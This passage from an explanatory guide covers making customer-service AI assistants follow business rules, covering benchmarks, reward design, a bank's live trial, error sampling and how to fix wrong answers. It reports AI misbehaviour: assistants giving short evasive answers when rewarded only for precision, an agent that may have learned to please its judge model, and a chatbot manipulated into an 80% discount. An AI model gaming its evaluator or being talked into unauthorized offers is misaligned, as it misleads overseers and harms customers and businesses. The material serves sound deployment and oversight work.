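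Kang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 on τ²-Bench, a successor to *τ-Bench* that adds a phone company scenario. The table shows pass^4, which counts a task as passed only if all four attempts succeed.

| Business | Without guidance | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Retailer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Phone company | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The gain for the retailer was too small to distinguish from chance. Its rules are mostly conditions that the assistant can check in any order, so a flowchart adds little, and the same is probably true of the headphones shop. An office that processes benefit applications in a fixed sequence would gain more from a flowchart.

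The separate model matters as much as the flowchart. On 40 of the phone company's tasks, pass^4 was 0.25 without either, 0.33 when the assistant got the flowchart but had to track its own progress, 0.35 when the separate model worked from the ordinary policy text, and 0.68 with both.

PolicyGuide also made the assistant harder to manipulate. When simulated airline customers invented reasons why they qualified for something, they succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 20% without guidance. The second model accepts facts about eligibility only if the airline's records confirm them, which probably explains much of the difference.

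The guidance costs $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation, and conversations take about five and a half times as long with it. The software stops only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, so an assistant can still make the change by immediately trying again. A shop using the software would still want a fixed limit in its payment system.

### Training the rules into the model

A deployer might avoid long instructions by training the model on its policy. Liu and colleagues did this with two open Qwen models, using paraphrases of the rules, questions about them and thousands of simulated cases. An identifying number then replaced the policy document in the model's input, which shortened the input by up to 97.3%.

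The weaker model improved greatly. The stronger one, Qwen3-32B, completed 47% of tasks under the most complex policy after training, compared with 53% when it was given the policy document instead. Its score on questions about the policy also fell, from 76 out of 100 with the document to 59 after the lightest training and 13 after the heaviest.

The bigger problem comes when a rule changes. When the researchers told the trained model about changes to part of the policy, it completed at most 25% of tasks. Training had also made the model worse at following a new policy that it could read. When the researchers replaced the whole policy and gave the model the new document in full, it completed at most 8% of tasks, while the untrained model completed 53% with a document supplied in the same way.

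If a shop trains a model on its rules and then shortens its return period from 30 days to 21, the model could give wrong answers for weeks unless the shop pays to train it again. The shop would also have no retrieved passage to cite or check. Training on the rules may suit a large company with a stable procedure and very heavy traffic, but refund terms and fees belong in documents that someone can edit.

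### Errors that no check against the rules can catch

All of these checks treat the policy documents as correct, so they will approve an answer that uses the outdated 14-day limit from last year's help article. A solver will prove from that limit that the customer is too late. The reviewers of the Korean financial assistant counted outdated reference documents among its errors. Finding this kind of mistake requires checking the documents against an outside source, such as the returns manager or the returns the warehouse actually accepts.

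The documents also contain nothing about the customer, so an assistant can state every rule correctly and still refund opened headphones. A logic check can show that the answer depends on a missing fact, but it can't supply the fact or detect that the assistant has assumed one. The eligibility program does better because it won't return a result until the entry about the box is filled in. Even then, the customer may be mistaken or lying, so the shop should not issue the refund until warehouse staff have seen the headphones.

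## Training, monitoring and correcting an assistant in service

Experienced staff often know rules that nobody has written down. An organization can find out what its documents lack by comparing them with these employees' past replies. No automatic check against the documents can reveal those gaps. T-Tech made this comparison for a bank's referral program, which pays customers a bonus for inviting friends, and used the results to train an assistant. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe the project, which they tested on live customers before launch, in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*.

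### Checking staff replies against the documents

An AI checker split 2,760 replies by human operators into 8,680 factual claims. It compared each claim with the program's rule documents and the customer records available to the assistant, and fully verified 74.8% of them. Editors had already revised the documents by then, so the verified share had been lower at the start.

A manual check suggested that the operators had made errors in at most about 5% of the examples inspected. About half of the unverified claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. Roughly 580 concerned rules missing from the documents, and about 480 concerned how staff handle cases, such as whether they can reconsider a decision.

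Developers can fix some of these gaps by giving the assistant access to more records, but only someone who knows the program can supply a missing rule. T-Tech's editors searched other company documents and, if they found nothing, asked the teams responsible. For example, they added the rule that a referral's status changes within 96 hours after the customer meets all the requirements. The editing took about five days.

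In a test of 100 examples, the checker found 90% of the real gaps, but about a third of its flags were false alarms, so a person has to read the flagged claims before changing any rules. A shop that tried this would probably find that its clerks accept returns until day 35 when the policy allows 30 days.

### Rewarding support and coverage

Operators' replies make poor training examples because an assistant that copies them would learn to state facts it can't look up. Stoianov and colleagues removed the unsupported claims from the replies and trained a model to imitate what was left, but only 55.2% of its responses addressed what the customer needed.

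They had more success using the verified claims as a list of points that a good answer might cover. For each of 4,270 past conversations, an open model called Qwen3.6-27B wrote eight responses. Another model scored them, and the training made the better ones more likely. The main part of the score was:

score = p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

Here p (precision) measures how well the retrieved evidence supports the assistant's claims, and c (coverage) measures how much of the operator's verified information the answer includes.

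Suppose an operator's reply contained four verified claims, and treat p and c as simple shares. An answer that makes two of those claims and no others has p = 1 and c = 0.5, so it scores 0.65. An answer that makes all four and adds an invented deadline has p = 0.8 and c = 1, so it scores 0.8. The answer with the invented deadline still scores higher, but the gap is smaller than under the F1 score, 2pc ÷ (p + c), which the researchers used first. F1 would give the same answers 0.67 and 0.89, so the change narrowed the gap from 0.22 to 0.15. A deployer that considers an invented deadline a critical error would want a heavier penalty.

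Both parts of the score are necessary. When the researchers rewarded only precision, the model learned to give short or evasive answers. When they rewarded only coverage, a judge model flagged 76.7% of its answers for unsupported claims or other errors.

Early versions also almost stopped consulting the documents, so the researchers added a small reward to the score for retrieving the relevant sections. They then lowered the score for answers that broke the program's rules or contained mistakes that human reviewers had often noticed, such as not saying when a bonus would arrive.

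The assistant looks up the rules in documents, so an editor can change a rule without retraining the model. This makes the approach much safer for refund terms than training a model to memorize them, although the study doesn't establish how well the assistant handles rule changes over time.

### Fewer unsupported claims, less relevant answers

The researchers compared assistants on 500 past conversations that the bank's old bot had passed to a human. The table also gives results from a nine-day trial with live customers, in which the old bot closed 63.3% of conversations without a human. The imitation-trained model learned from GPT-5.5's handling of past conversations, excluding those with flagged answers.

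| Assistant | Answers flagged by the judge | Responses that addressed the customer's need | Live conversations closed without a human | Critical errors in live conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 85.2% | Not reported |
| Imitation-trained model | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Final agent | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 0.9% |

The final agent gave a text answer in 88.9% of the test conversations, more than either of the others, so its low rate of flagged answers didn't come from declining to answer. But its responses addressed the customer's need less often, which a deployer who looked only at the flagged answers would have missed.

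The 8.6% isn't a reliable estimate of what share of customers the agent would mislead. GPT-5.5 judged answers during both training and testing, so the agent may have learned to give answers that GPT-5.5 favors. Another model, Kimi K3, flagged much smaller shares of both models' answers, but the final agent still had the lower rate, at 1.5% compared with 4.5% for the imitation-trained model.

Better search would hardly have helped. When the researchers gave the final agent the correct passages instead of its search results in 207 conversations that required the rule documents, the share of flagged answers went from 8.3% to 8.2%. Supplying the right documents helped much more in Shi and colleagues' simulated bank, but that bank had 698 documents, while T-Tech's collection had only 12 files. A deployer with a short, well-kept set of rules should probably focus on how the model uses them.

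### The live trial

T-Tech then ran an eight-day trial with about 35,000 conversations, randomly assigning customers to the old bot or the final agent. The share of conversations closed without a human rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. Human operators spent 30.4% less time per customer.

Counting closed conversations as successes includes those where the customer believed a wrong answer and left. The share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which is reassuring, but someone wrongly told that no bonus is due may never write back.

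T-Tech's trained assessors, who didn't know which system had handled each case, found at least one error in 9.3% of the interactions they reviewed with the new agent, compared with 25.9% for the old bot. Actions unrelated to what the customer wanted fell from 17.1% to 1.5%, which accounted for most of the improvement. Advice unrelated to the customer's needs rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, which could be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that the agent understood requests better than the old bot, which chose from prewritten answers, but weak evidence that it stated the rules more accurately.

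In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, the assessors found critical errors in five (0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.6%). T-Tech had been willing to accept any rate below 5%, which seems far too lenient for an assistant whose errors could cost people money. At 100,000 answers a year, that limit would allow almost 5,000 critical errors.

The company was testing its own system, in one language and on one narrow program. The agent could look up records but couldn't pay a bonus or change an account. In reviews during the first 25 days after launch, assessors found some kind of error in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations. T-Tech therefore couldn't rely on the trial's figure of 9.3% after launch, although the agent didn't necessarily get worse, since the mix of customers may have changed.

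### How many conversations to review

The CMA advises businesses to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review an AI agent's exchanges with customers, as well as complaints and feedback. For refunds, the reviewer should check that decisions reflect what the customer asked for and any differences in time limits or amounts. The CMA doesn't suggest how many exchanges to read, but finding rare errors requires reading many.

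As in testing, if n randomly chosen conversations contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − r)^n, which is about 5% when r equals 3/n. The shop would need 1,500 conversations without a critical error to show that it meets its limit of 0.2%. If it set a looser limit of 0.5% for routine reviews, it would need only 600.

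A good assistant can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.25%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 600 conversations without an error. The shop can allow for an error or two by planning a larger sample, since about 950 conversations with one error, or 1,260 with two, support the same conclusion. The shop has to choose the sample size in advance, because a reviewer who keeps reading until the numbers look good will eventually pass an assistant that should fail.

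The limit applies separately to each kind of question. If a tenth of January's conversations concern holiday returns, a random sample of 600 contains only about 60 of them. If the shop finds no errors in those 60, it can rule out only error rates above 5%, so it should draw an additional sample of holiday returns conversations.

A judge model can direct reviewers to suspicious conversations, but reviewers also need to read some that it didn't flag. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations in January and the judge flags 500. Staff read all 500 and find 15 critical errors, which is 0.15% of all conversations. They then read 600 of the other 9,500 and find none, but up to 0.5% of those 9,500, or about 47 conversations, could still contain critical errors. The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.62%, which is above the 0.5% limit.

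Medical researchers face the same problem with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that readers of the claim "no serious adverse effects were seen" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters in chat reviews too, because people miss things. When Stoianov and colleagues examined disagreements between their judge model and human assessors, they found 40 answers where only the judge had identified missing information. In 139 of the 1,025 answers, people had flagged errors because the review screen garbled the currency symbols.

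Complaints can reveal a problem quickly but can't show how common it is. Drug-safety guidance warns against estimating the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Complaints about an assistant probably leave out many of the people it wrongly refused.

### Preserving the evidence

Suppose someone at the shop takes the holiday notice down too early, on December 26, and the assistant starts refusing valid returns. A reviewer discovers this on January 12.

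The shop should first stop the assistant from answering questions about holiday returns and send them to staff. It should then save the evidence before anyone repairs anything, since restoring the notice could erase the only sign that it was missing. The record for each answer should include:

- the full conversation, with the time of each message
- the passages the assistant retrieved and the version of the rules in force
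- the customer records it saw and any actions it took
- the versions of the model and its instructions, and the results of any automatic checks

A record like this would have shown what went wrong at Cursor. The shop also needs one to defend itself, because missing evidence counted against Air Canada.

Many disputes begin long after the chat. Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot 86 days after talking to its chatbot, and the tribunal ruled more than a year after the conversation. A company that deleted its chats after 60 days would have had only the customer's copy. Keeping every conversation forever creates privacy risks, so a sensible compromise might be to keep records only while customers can still bring a claim, and to restrict who can read them.

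Some disputes can be settled without a technical explanation. In *DRN-5940602*, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial companies, considered a Halifax customer's complaint that the bank's live chat had given him incorrect information and closed without a response. The decision doesn't make clear whether he was talking to a person or a machine. Halifax couldn't explain why the chat had closed, but the ombudsman didn't require it to, and thought £50 was enough compensation for the trouble with the chat. That was a reasonable way to settle one small complaint, but it wouldn't help the bank prevent similar ones.

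### Finding everyone who got the same answer

When one customer complains about an assistant's answer, hundreds of others may have had the same problem. The shop can't find them by searching for one sentence, because the model words each reply differently. It should list every conversation between December 26 and January 12 that involved a purchase from November 1 to December 24 and ended in a refusal. Some customers won't have given a purchase date, so staff will have to check their orders. The shop should include doubtful cases, because leaving out an affected customer is a worse mistake than including some who weren't affected.

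Customers usually can't force a company to find out who else was given the same wrong information. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5671811* concerns an inaccurate script that Barclays used when customers opened certain products. The complainant said the script had been wrong for ten years and asked how many people had heard it. Barclays agreed to amend the script but didn't answer the question. The ombudsman declined to consider other customers, who would have to complain themselves, and said regulating the bank was the Financial Conduct Authority's job.

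When the CMA issued its first fine under its new powers, in a case that didn't involve AI, it also ordered the business to refund more than £760,000 in booking fees to affected consumers and to report on its progress, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. A shop that finds its affected customers early can repay them before a regulator gets involved, or within the 30 days that New York's S5668 would allow.

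A quick correction can prevent much of the loss. Suppose a shop's assistant told 120 customers that opened electronics qualify for a cash refund, and 45 have already posted their parcels. The other 75 have probably lost nothing yet, and an email that day would give them the right information before they send anything back. After that email, they would also find it hard to argue that they reasonably relied on the original answer. For people who left no contact details, the shop can post a notice on its returns page and have the assistant mention the error when someone asks about returns.

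### Honoring or refusing a wrong answer

The few published accounts of companies deciding whether to honor a bot's answer mostly involve large sums or angry customers. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) describes a Toronto dealership that first refused to honor its chatbot's offer and then changed its mind. Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell his car back to the dealership, and "Quinn", which he didn't know was a chatbot, texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car. A salesperson then called to withdraw the offer and said the dealership would pay at most C$20,000.

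The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC News contacted it. The sales manager said that a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the debt for the price the dealership would pay. It isn't clear that a court would have enforced the offer. motors.mega.mu's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) reports that Giacomelli accepted it, while Edelstein reports that he had asked for slightly more. A lawyer CBC consulted still thought Giacomelli could reasonably believe he had a deal with the dealership, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in".

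The dealership paid the extra C$7,162.79 only after a reporter called, so it got bad publicity as well. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) argues that a chatbot shouldn't make a binding purchase offer without human approval. Requiring approval would have stopped this error even if the chatbot had misread the figure.

A small British business refused to honor a discount its chatbot had given. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts the case from the owner's Reddit post. A customer spent an hour persuading the chatbot to create a discount code and raise the discount to 80%, then placed a large order. The owner canceled the order and returned the deposit. The Ukrainian site dev.ua reports that the customer had threatened to sue, and that the chatbot had worked well for more than six months before this. Only the owner's version is public, but if it is accurate,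 refusing was fair, because the customer had good reason to doubt the discount and got his deposit back.

Most wrong answers are less dramatic, and the right response depends mainly on whether the error favored the customer. Customers who were wrongly refused holiday returns are still entitled to them under the shop's rule. If the shop finds 400 of these customers and each returns an $80 purchase, it pays $32,000, which it would have owed without the error. Some will need an extension, because a customer emailed on January 30 has little time to meet a January 31 deadline.

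When an assistant's answer was too generous, the organization can either keep the promise or pay for what the customer lost by believing it. The Financial Ombudsman Service aims for the second, trying to put people back where they would have been without the error. The Barclays customer received nothing because he had spotted the mistake at once and wasn't misled. A clear warning can also count against the customer. In *DRN-5988080*, the ombudsman didn't let a Scottish Widows customer rely on an incorrect annuity quote, partly because the quote had warned that the terms might change.

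Keeping the promise is often simpler for small amounts. The 45 customers who returned opened headphones would have received $80 each in store credit anyway. Paying them $3,600 in cash costs the shop some future sales, but arguing with each customer over whether they would have kept the headphones could easily cost more. If the assistant has invented a $5,000 benefit, paying people's actual losses makes more sense. If a statute or a filed rate forbids the payment, the organization should still explain the mistake.

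Whatever the shop decides, it should treat everyone who received the same answer and acted on it the same way, so that refunds don't depend on who complains most. *AI Gone Wild*, a commentary on the Air Canada case by the law firm Manatt, recommends formal procedures for customer service staff to follow when an automated answer differs from official policy. The procedure could let a clerk honor errors of up to, say, $100 and refer larger ones to the returns manager. If the shop is insured, it also has to speak to its insurer before promising large payments.

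### Repairing and retesting

The CMA tells businesses to act quickly when an AI agent may be breaking consumer law, for example by refining its prompts or workflows. Speed matters most when the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers, and a business that delays may break the law. But changing the instructions won't help if the fault lies elsewhere, so the shop should first use the record to find the cause.

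| What the record shows | What to repair |
|---|---|
| The assistant repeated an outdated page, or the current rule was missing | Correct the documents, including any copies the assistant can search |
| The right rule existed but the search missed it | Change the search, or add the words customers use to the rule's entry |
| The assistant had the right rule and applied it wrongly | Move the decision into code, add a check or change the model |
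| No rule covers the question | Have the rule's owner decide, and hand off such questions until then |

It can be hard to stop an assistant from misapplying rules by giving it better instructions. Stoianov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 propose 50 sets of revised instructions for the Qwen model before its special training. The best set reduced flagged answers only from 68.6% to 58.6%, and the model also addressed customers' needs less often. Their training reduced flagged answers much more, but a small shop is unlikely to have thousands of suitable conversations to train on. It could have a program calculate the deadline instead.

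After the repair, the shop should rerun the conversations that went wrong. T-Tech's test software replays a past conversation and returns the customer records the assistant requests as they stood at the time. With current records, the test might pass or fail just because the customer's order has since changed.

One correct reply isn't enough to show that the repair worked. Thirty correct replies in a row rule out only an error rate above about 10% for that question, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. The shop should also retest the case of an ineligible customer, such as the one who bought headphones on December 25, and then rerun its full test set in case the repair has broken something else.

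The shop also has to start a new sample of live conversations, because the 600 it reviewed came from the assistant as it was before the repair. It has to do this again whenever the supplier changes the model.
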